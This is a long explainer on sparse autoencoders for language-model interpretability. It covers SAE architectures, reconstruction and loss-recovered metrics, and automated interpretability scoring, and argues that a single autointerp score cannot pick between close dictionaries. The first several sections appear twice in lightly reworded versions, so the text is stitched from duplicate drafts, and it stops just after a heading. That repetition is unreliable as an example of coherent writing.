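# Choosing among sparse dictionaries when interpretability and utility metrics disagree

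## What a sparse dictionary is and which settings have to be chosen

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. This list is called a dictionary, and so is the trained SAE as a whole. SAEs are part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as punctuation or female names, so that they can use the dictionary to tell what the network represents at a given word.

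Anyone who trains an SAE must first choose several settings, and each combination gives a different dictionary for the same network. Researchers then score these dictionaries, and which one scores best often depends on the metric.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds a vector of numbers for every token. The individual entries of this vector, called neurons, would be the natural units to interpret, but most are polysemantic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how one such neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts.

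The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. If the network stores 20,000 features there, some directions must overlap, and a readout along one also picks up others. This is tolerable when only a few features are present at once, because overlapping features then rarely occur together. But a single neuron then takes part in representing many features.

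Some neurons in the same layer may respond to only one concept, perhaps because the network gives each of its most frequent features its own neuron. Shi and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise without any overlap, if the feature directions are perpendicular to each other but do not line up with the neurons. In both cases, the feature to look for is a direction in the whole vector. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) adds that the method's value doesn't depend on the superposition hypothesis, because a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if the network represented part of its computation in some other way.

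### Encoder, decoder and loss

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, write the basic design in three lines:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a matrix $W_E$ and adds a bias $b_E$, then ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The output $h$ has one entry for each unit of the SAE. These units are called latents, and a latent is active when its entry is above zero.

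The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_D$. If three latents are active with values 4, 2 and 1, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is four times the first direction, plus twice the second, plus the third, plus a constant bias $b_D$.

The third line is the training loss. Its first term is the squared error between the activation and its reconstruction. Its second term, the sparsity penalty, adds up the values of all latents (the L1 norm) and multiplies the sum by $\lambda$, a number the trainer picks. An extra active latent therefore lowers the loss only if it cuts the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. Trainers usually fix every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise training could shrink the values in $h$ and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

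### Width, L0 and architecture

Width is the number of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, set it as a multiple of the length of the activation vector. The dictionaries in SAEBench have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one with 16 million on OpenAI's GPT-4. Some latents stop firing during training, so width can overstate the number in use. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in an earlier dictionary were live, whereas 7% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead.

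Widening a dictionary also changes what its latents represent. In feature splitting, a latent for a general concept such as punctuation is replaced by separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that when the width doubles, only a third of the latents in the larger dictionary represent new concepts. The rest represent much the same concepts as the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

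L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Trainers want to control L0, but it is a count that changes in jumps, which makes it awkward for gradient-based training. They use the L1 penalty as a substitute, but it also makes the values of active latents too small, an effect called shrinkage. For example, if a latent should have the value 1 and $\lambda$ is also 1, training minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, which gives $f = 1/2$, half the correct value. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured shrinkage with a test that Gao and colleagues had proposed, which keeps an SAE's choice of active latents and re-fits only their values. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, the re-fit closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the values by nearly a quarter on average.

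This defect motivated much of the work on SAE architectures, which are the rules for enforcing sparsity or ordering latents. The ReLU architecture is the baseline just described. A Gated SAE uses one encoder path to determine which latents are active and another to estimate their values, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first path.

TopK drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the others to zero, so the trainer sets L0 directly. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of tokens, with an average of $k$ per token. Suppose $k = 2$ and there are two tokens, the first with latent values 9, 7 and 6 and the second with 5, 1 and 0.5. TopK keeps 9 and 7 from the first and 5 and 1 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 9, 7, 6 and 5. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the rationale that complex samples can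 then use more latents and simple ones fewer. Outside training there is no fixed batch, so BatchTopK uses a single global threshold instead, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta$. Values below $\theta$ become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. With $\theta = 2$, an input of 1.5 gives 0 and an input of 3 gives 3. Lowering an ordinary ReLU's bias by 2 would also zero the 1.5, but it would shrink the 3 to 1. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train these thresholds with a penalty on L0 itself, using an estimated gradient because the exact one is zero almost everywhere.

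Matryoshka training concerns the order of the latents, and a trainer can combine it with any of several sparsity rules. Bussmann and colleagues paired it with BatchTopK in a dictionary of 65,536 latents with four smaller ones nested inside, consisting of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents. Each of the five has to rebuild the activation without help from later latents, and the training loss adds up the five reconstruction errors:

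$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of five sizes, and the last term is an auxiliary loss from TopK training. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the whole input without the later ones, so they tend to represent general concepts, while the later ones can represent more specific concepts. Training took about 50% longer with the five nested dictionaries.

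### Measuring reconstruction

The simplest measure of fidelity is the mean squared error between activations and reconstructions. It depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers usually divide it by the error from always predicting the average activation. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained, and subtracting it from one gives the explained variance. At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka dictionary explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for a BatchTopK dictionary.

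A small error can still fall on something the model relies on. Loss recovered therefore measures the effect on the model's own predictions. The experimenter replaces the activation with its reconstruction in the middle of a run and records the model's next-token loss (its cross-entropy, lower being better):

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $H^{*}$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. If these losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 11.0, loss recovered is $(3.2 - 11.0)/(3.0 - 11.0) = 0.975$, or 97.5%. A perfect reconstruction would give 100%, and a reconstruction of all zeros would give 0%.

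The weakness of this measure is that it depends on $H_0$. If zeros had raised the loss only to 5.0 in the same example, an SAE that did the same damage would have scored 90%. In practice, zeroing the main activation vector at a layer does so much damage that nearly any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent dictionary scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. I would therefore be cautious about high percentages on this measure.

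## What a sparse dictionary is and which settings have to be chosen

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. This list is called a dictionary, as is the trained SAE as a whole. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as punctuation or female names, so that people can use the dictionary to tell what the network represents at a given word.

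Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose several settings first, and each combination gives a different dictionary for the same network. Researchers then score these dictionaries on several metrics, and the dictionary that scores best often differs from one metric to another.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds a vector of numbers for every token. Individual neurons, which correspond to single entries of this vector, are the natural units to interpret, but most are polysemantic. This means that one neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes.

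The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A 1,000-dimensional space can hold at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. If the network stores 20,000 features in it, some of their directions must overlap, and a readout along one direction also picks up other features. This interference is tolerable when only a few features are present at once, because overlapping features then rarely occur together. But a single neuron takes part in many features.

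However, some neurons in the same layer may respond to only one concept, possibly because the most frequent features each get their own neuron. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise without any overlap, if the feature directions are perpendicular but do not line up with the neurons. In both cases, the search is for a direction in the whole vector. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, add that the method's usefulness doesn't depend on the superposition hypothesis, because a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if it missed part of the model's computation.

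### Encoder, decoder and loss

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, write the basic design in three lines:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a matrix $W_E$, adds a bias $b_E$, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces every negative result with zero. The output $h$ has one entry for each unit of the SAE. These units are called latents, and a latent is active when its entry is above zero.

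The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_D$. If three latents are active with values 4, 2 and 1, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is four times the first direction, plus twice the second, plus the third, plus a constant bias $b_D$.

The third line is the training loss. Its first term is the squared error between the activation and its reconstruction. Its second term, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of all latent values (the L1 norm) multiplied by $\lambda$, which the trainer picks. An extra active latent therefore lowers the loss only if it cuts the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. Trainers usually also fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain, training could shrink the values in $h$ and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower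 the penalty without making the code sparser.

### Width, L0 and architecture

Width is the number of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, set it as a multiple of the length of the activation vector. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million on OpenAI's GPT-4. The stated width can overstate the number of usable latents, because some stop firing during training and are counted as dead. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in an earlier dictionary by Templeton and colleagues were alive, while 7% of those in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead.

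Greater width also changes what the latents represent. In feature splitting, a latent for a general concept such as punctuation is replaced by separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and no general punctuation latent remains. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leask and colleagues that when the width doubles, only a third of the latents in the larger dictionary represent new concepts. The rest represent much the same information as the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

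L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Trainers want to control L0, but it is a count and changes in jumps, which makes it awkward for gradient-based training. The L1 penalty is used instead, but it also pushes the values of active latents below what they should be, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a latent should have the value 1 and $\lambda$ is also 1. Training then minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, and the minimum is at $f = 1/2$, half the correct value. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured shrinkage with a test proposed by Gao and colleagues, which keeps an SAE's choice of active latents and re-fits only their values. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, the re-fit closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the values by nearly a quarter on average.

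Several newer architectures (the rules by which an SAE enforces sparsity or orders its latents) were designed to remove this defect. The ReLU architecture is the baseline above. A Gated SAE's encoder has one path that selects which latents are active and another that estimates their values, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first path.

TopK drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token, setting the others to zero, so the trainer fixes L0 directly. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of tokens, with $k$ per token on average. For example, suppose $k = 2$ and a batch has two tokens, with latent values 9, 7 and 6 on the first and 5, 1 and 0.5 on the second. TopK keeps 9 and 7 from the first and 5 and 1 from the second, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 9, 7, 6 and 5. This lets complex samples use more latents and simple ones fewer,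 which is the rationale in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). After training, BatchTopK uses a single global threshold instead, so that the result for one input does not depend on the rest of its batch, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta$. Values below $\theta$ become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. With $\theta = 2$, an input of 1.5 gives 0 and an input of 3 gives 3. An ordinary ReLU with its bias lowered by 2 would also zero the 1.5, but it would shrink the 3 to 1. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) penalise L0 itself and train the thresholds with an estimated gradient, because the step at $\theta$ makes the exact gradient unusable.

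Matryoshka training concerns the order of the latents, and it works with more than one sparsity rule. Bussmann and colleagues combined it with BatchTopK in a dictionary of 65,536 latents with four smaller ones nested inside, made up of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents. Each of the five has to rebuild the activation without help from later latents, and the training loss adds up the five reconstruction errors (plus an auxiliary term):

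$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of five sizes. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, so they tend to represent general concepts, and the later ones can represent more specific concepts. The nesting made training take about 50% longer.

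### Measuring reconstruction

The simplest measure of fidelity is the mean squared error between activations and reconstructions. This error depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers usually divide it by the error of always predicting the average activation. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained, and subtracting that fraction from one gives the explained variance. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary of Bussmann and colleagues explained 70% of the variance, and a BatchTopK dictionary explained 72%.

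A small error can still fall on something the model relies on. Loss recovered therefore measures the effect on the model's own predictions. The experimenter replaces the activation with its reconstruction in the middle of a run and records the model's next-token loss (its cross-entropy, lower being better):

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $H^{*}$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace it. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 11.0, loss recovered is $(3.2 - 11.0)/(3.0 - 11.0) = 0.975$, or 97.5%. A perfect reconstruction would give 100%, and an all-zero one would give 0%.

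A loss recovered in the high nineties is weak evidence that a dictionary is faithful, because the score depends on $H_0$, the loss after zeroing. If zeroing had raised the loss only to 5.0 in the same example, an SAE that did the same damage would have scored 90%. Zeroing the residual stream, the vector that carries information from layer to layer, is so destructive that even poor reconstructions score well by comparison. The 16-million-latent dictionary of Gao and colleagues reached 98.2% on this measure, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

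### Why the training loss cannot settle the choice

At a given width, fewer active latents normally mean a worse reconstruction, so researchers train each architecture at several sparsity levels and plot fidelity against L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for comparable fidelity. JumpReLU SAEs later matched or beat both Gated and TopK SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 9B. These plots can rank architectures at a fixed L0, but they don't show which L0 to use.

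The losses of two candidates often aren't comparable, because the loss depends on $\lambda$, which changes from one sparsity level to the next, and TopK has no penalty term at all. Reconstruction error alone isn't a fair basis for comparing dictionaries of different widths either. Gao and colleagues call that comparison unfair because a wider dictionary is a looser bottleneck and reaches a low error more easily.

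They and Karvonen and colleagues both describe the extreme case of this, a dictionary with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1. It could hold a separate direction for every activation the model ever produces, so exactly one latent would fire for each token and reconstruct the activation perfectly. No other dictionary could beat it on sparsity and reconstruction together. But it would explain nothing, because it would only list the activations without breaking them into shared parts.

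We have no list of a real language model's true features to check a dictionary against, but one can write such a list for artificial data, as Bussmann and colleagues did. They built a tree of features in a 20-dimensional space, where a specific feature appears only together with its more general parent, and trained an ordinary SAE with as many latents as there were features. Its latents for general features did not activate when a more specific feature was present. This lowers the loss because coding a comma as "punctuation" and "comma" takes two active latents, whereas a comma latent whose direction already includes the punctuation part takes one. So even with the right number of latents, the sparser code did not match the true features.

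### The size of the choice

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven architectures, the six above plus p-annealing, which changes the loss function. They used three widths and six target values of L0 (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640). A full grid of these settings has 3 × 6 × 7 = 126 candidates for one layer of one model, and varying the layer, the training data or the random seed would add more. When Bussmann and colleagues wrote, the standard advice was to train dictionaries in a range of sizes and evaluate each one, which they call costly.

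The question is which of these dictionaries to use when the best one depends on the metric. In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, for example, Matryoshka dictionaries did worse than TopK and BatchTopK on reconstruction but better on most of the tests of whether latents detect and separate concepts. A user might choose by a single automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can use a written explanation of a latent to predict where it fires. A suite of metrics gives a fuller picture, but the user then has to decide how much each one counts. The user can also skip the general scores and test the candidates on the intended task, provided that the task is known in advance and has a measurable result.

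## How the automated interpretability score works, and the case for choosing by it alone

A dictionary's automated interpretability score, or autointerp score, is a language model's average accuracy at predicting where a sample of the dictionary's latents fire, using only written explanations of those latents. Someone with 126 candidate dictionaries could score each one and keep the one with the highest score.

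### From a latent to a score

Karvonen and colleagues sample 1,000 live latents from each dictionary. They run the language model and the SAE over 2 million tokens of text, in 128-token sequences, and record where each latent fires and how strongly. For each latent, they pick the sequences with the strongest activations and add others, favouring those with higher activations. They mark the tokens on which the latent fires and show the sequences to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which writes a short explanation of the latent.

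Next comes a test set of 14 sequences per latent. Two are the latent's strongest activating sequences, two more come from the rest of its activating text (again favouring higher activations), and ten are random control sequences. A language model acting as judge gets the explanation and the 14 sequences, shuffled and without marks, and predicts which of them make the latent fire. The score is the judge's accuracy:

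$$s_i = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{j=1}^{14} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_{ij} = y_{ij}] \qquad\qquad S = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} s_i$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is 1 if latent $i$ fires on sequence $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{ij}$ is the judge's prediction. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two agree. The score of latent $i$ is $s_i$, and the score of the dictionary is $S$.

For example, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a latent for Google's Gemma 2 9B that fires on "buffer" in its various senses, but also on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". Suppose its test set has two sequences about buffer zones, one about film buffs, one about Buffy and ten about other things. If the explanation mentions only things that separate or protect, the judge picks the two buffer-zone sequences, misses the other two and rejects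 the ten controls, for a score of 12 out of 14, or 0.86. An explanation that also mentions buffs and Buffy could bring the score to 1. In the paper's test, the narrow explanation of this latent scored 0.74 and the broad one 0.93. The latent was the same both times, so a poor explanation can cause a low score.

The scale also depends on the test set. SAEBench uses 14 sequences, ten of them controls, so a judge that always answers "does not fire" scores 0.71. Paulo and colleagues usually test each latent on 100 activating and 100 non-activating sequences, where the same judge would score 0.5. A score of 0.75 is therefore only 0.04 above this baseline in SAEBench but 0.25 above it in their set-up, so scores from the two should not be compared directly.

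### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The method goes back to Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2023 used GPT-4 to explain single neurons in GPT-2. Their test, simulation scoring, is more demanding because the judge has to predict how strongly the neuron fires at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This takes so much computation that researchers usually ran it on a small number of examples per neuron, with the strongest activations over-represented.

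Paulo and colleagues replaced the predicted strengths with yes-or-no answers. They reasoned that an SAE latent is inactive on almost all text, so predicting when it is on or off already captures most of its variation. In detection, the judge reads a sequence and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the sequence are marked, and the judge assesses whether they fit the explanation. The SAEBench score is a form of detection.

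To check these methods against human judgment, Paulo and colleagues had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 pieces of text. The costs below are for 100 test sequences per latent. Simulation has a range of costs because the judge can predict all tokens at once or one at a time.

| Method | What the judge predicts | Cost per 100,000 latents, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 latents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correlation with human ratings |
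|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Strength at each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | $31,500 to $219,100 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether the latent fires in the sequence | $588 | $5,500 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are right | $676 | $6,200 | 0.69 |

The cheap methods agree with human judgments about as well as the expensive one, but scores from different methods can disagree. One latent's explanation described verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" clearly fits the explanation, but 0.43 on detection, because many English sentences contain such a verb and the judge could not identify which ones activate the latent. Another latent, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge easily identified a marked link but could not predict which part of the address activates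 the latent. Over 800 explanations, detection correlated at 0.73 with fuzzing and 0.44 with simulation. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one method where possible, and a user who wants a single autointerp score still has to choose which method to use.

A judge's accuracy can also come from the way the test is built. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a rule that ignores the explanation and checks only whether the middle token is marked. This rule beat the language-model judges on their own stored fuzzing tests.

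### Scoring without a written explanation

The "buffer" example shows that an autointerp score mixes the quality of the latent with the quality of its explanation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, remove the explanation. Their judge sees five short texts and has to find the intruder, the one that does not activate the latent. The other four all activate it at a similar strength. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. If the four activating texts share a recognisable property, the intruder should stand out, even if that property is hard to put into words.

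They tried this on 56 latents from SAEs for a language model with 135 million parameters. People found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the strongest tenth of a latent's activations. Across the latents, human accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, 0.69 with fuzzing scores, and 0.50 with detection scores. The correlation was only 0.48 for a faster version that compares the texts with a small embedding model, which turns each text into a vector.

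This comparison favours the intruder test somewhat, because the people were also doing the intruder task. They also wrote the paper, and each latent's human score is based on only 10 to 20 trials. Still, two human labellers agreed with each other at 0.87 on a smaller set of 40 latents, so a strong language model comes close to replacing a person on this task. The weak result for detection matters more for choosing a dictionary, because SAEBench uses detection.

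### The case for a single number

An autointerp score needs no labelled concepts, whereas sparse probing needs labelled examples to test whether a classifier that sees only a few latents can detect a known concept. SAEBench's sparse probing covers 35 classification tasks from five datasets. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests with labelled concepts examine only a fraction of each dictionary's latents. Autointerp samples from all the live latents, including those for concepts that nobody has labelled.

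The automated interpretability score is also quick and inexpensive to compute. On one consumer graphics card, the autointerp test took Karvonen and colleagues 9 minutes for a dictionary of 16,000 latents, with no preparation. The full suite took 110 minutes per dictionary, after 152 minutes of one-off preparation. For 126 candidates of that size, autointerp would take about 19 hours and the full suite more than 230. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, running detection on 1,000 latents with Llama 70B as the judge costs about $6.

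A single score also gives a complete ranking, with no need to weigh one metric against another. Karvonen and colleagues don't combine their metrics into one number because, they say, any weighting would be arbitrary.

The best argument for choosing by the automated interpretability score alone is that people who use a dictionary to understand a model need correct explanations, and the score comes close to measuring that. It tests the explanations directly and agrees reasonably well with human ratings, whereas explained variance and L0 are only indirect evidence. It also ranks the clear cases correctly. For Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.51 for randomly assigned explanations and at most 0.62 for the model's own neurons. A dictionary with 16,000 latents scored 0.73, and one with 131,000 scored 0.76.

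Research on vision models gives this argument some further support. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adapts the autointerp score to SAEs for these models and reports a user study in which the score matched people's judgments of explanation quality. Other standard interpretability metrics correlated neither with this score nor with one another. If metrics disagree and only one has been checked against human judgment, it is reasonable to give that one more weight. But the paper concludes that no SAE design is right for every purpose and that evaluation should draw on knowledge of the task.

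### What the average leaves out

The procedure examines only the text on which a latent fires, not what the latent does inside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *Evaluating Explanations* that a valid mechanistic explanation must identify a chain of causes, not just a statistical correlation. An autointerp score measures correlation. Shi and colleagues point out that a network might not use a feature even if the feature has a good description in words.

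A latent can also score poorly when its effect on the model's output is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. To find such cases, they added a latent's direction to the model's activations while it was writing, and measured how much easier it became to guess the explanation from the resulting text. In one late layer of Gemma 2 9B, this intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score. A user who averages fuzzing scores would therefore mark a dictionary down for some latents whose effects are easy to describe, which are the ones they would want for steering the model.

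Missing concepts don't lower the score either, because the average covers only the latents that exist. If feature splitting replaces a general punctuation latent with several narrower ones, each is easy to explain, so the average may well go up. Reconstruction isn't part of the score, so a dictionary could leave out much of the activation and still score well.

The sample excludes dead latents and can miss rare ones, because the test requires text on which the latent fires. In a dictionary with 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15% did not fire at all. In one with 16,000 latents, about 10% fired fewer than 200 times. The average score can therefore leave out a larger share of a wide dictionary than of a narrow one.

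The score can also miss near-duplicate latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, reports that SAEs contain clusters of latents that seem to represent similar concepts but fire in different contexts. If ten latents all have the explanation "flowers", each can score well against random controls, since random text rarely mentions flowers. The judge never has to identify which of the ten fires on a given sentence. Paulo and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest taking some controls from text that activates similar latents.

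Finally, an average doesn't show how much scores vary between latents. The median detection score in the 131,000-latent dictionary was 0.74, but the middle half of its latents ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. For the 16,000-latent dictionary, the median was 0.70 and the range 0.59 to 0.79. The medians differ by only 0.04, much less than the scores vary within either dictionary. Suppose every latent in one dictionary scores 0.75, while in another half score 0.95 and half score 0.55. Both average 0.75, but someone who plans to discard the poorly explained latents should prefer the second, while someone who has to interpret whichever latents fire on a given input may prefer the first. A user can fix this problem by looking at the whole distribution, which requires no extra scoring.

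### How well it separates architectures

All this would matter less if the score could still be used to identify the better architecture. In August 2024, Anthropic's researchers tested whether it could by training six kinds of SAE on a medium-sized model, with about 260,000 latents in the standard version. They used two tests in which the judge sees examples of text that activates a latent instead of a written explanation.

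In the contrastive test, Claude writes two sentences that are as similar as possible except that only one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. The researchers take latents that fire on one sentence and not the other, and the judge guesses which sentence each latent fired on. In the sort test, the judge sees examples for two latents and decides which of the two fires on another piece of text.

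The newer variants all beat the ordinary ReLU SAE but scored about the same as one another. The researchers concluded that their tests were probably not sensitive enough to distinguish the newer variants. They warned against reading much into the small differences and suggested that ease of use or robustness at larger scale might matter more. They also said that fully assessing SAE quality would require a diverse set of tests.

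From many possible metrics, the researchers kept three that improved when the training loss of ordinary SAEs improved, assuming that a lower loss means better latents. The metrics were partly chosen to agree with the loss, so they are not fully independent evidence that the newer variants are more interpretable.

Human raters had similar trouble. Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked raters to judge latents without telling them whether each came from a Gated or a ReLU SAE. Five raters judged 150 latents from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. For each latent, the rater looked for an explanation and then answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the latent was interpretable. The researchers scored these answers 2, 1 and 0 and compared pairs of latents that shared a model, layer, position in the network and rater.

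On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated SAEs scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.06. The researchers concluded only that Gated latents are at least comparable to ReLU latents. The difference is small, but 171 pairs is also a small sample, and halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many.

Defenders of the single score can reply that a tie is useful. If the newer architectures really are equally readable, they should score the same, and the user can pick whichever is easiest to train. I think this is correct, but the user is then choosing by ease of training and has used the autointerp score only to narrow the options.

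They can also reply that the tests are too easy or too small. Random controls are easy to reject, and running detection on 10,000 latents would cost only about $60 at the prices above. More latents would make the average more precise, although the same dictionary's score would still vary somewhat between evaluations with different random seeds. Harder controls should help with near-duplicates, but Anthropic's contrastive test already used closely matched sentences and still did not separate the newer variants. I would therefore use an autointerp score to reject clearly worse dictionaries, but not to choose between two good ones whose scores are close.

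## What a suite of metrics shows that one score hides

Two dictionaries with nearly the same autointerp score can differ greatly in feature absorption. Bussmann and colleagues found Matryoshka and BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B about equally readable, but at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.05 for Matryoshka. Absorption, which they also saw in artificial data, occurs when a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, a latent for female names may fire on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because "Lily" has its own latent. The explanation "female names" would still score well on autointerp, since random control text rarely contains "Lily".

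SAEBench is meant to expose such differences. Karvonen and colleagues group its eight metrics under four headings: reconstruction, interpretability, concept detection and disentanglement (whether separate concepts have separate latents).

### The dictionaries in the benchmark

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 dictionaries for the benchmark. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the number at 252, covering all 126 combinations of architecture, width and L0 for each of two language models. Half are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and the rest are for layer 8 of Pythia-160M, which has less than a tenth as many parameters.

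All dictionaries for a given model were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in score should come from the settings rather than the data. Architectures that use a sparsity penalty can't match a target L0 exactly, and the L0 values in the results go up to about 1,000, well above the highest target.

Two of the eight metrics are loss recovered and the autointerp score. The other six test how the dictionary handles something a person chose in advance, such as a profession or a first letter, so unlike the autointerp score, they can fall when the dictionary lacks a concept.

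### Testing whether latents detect a concept

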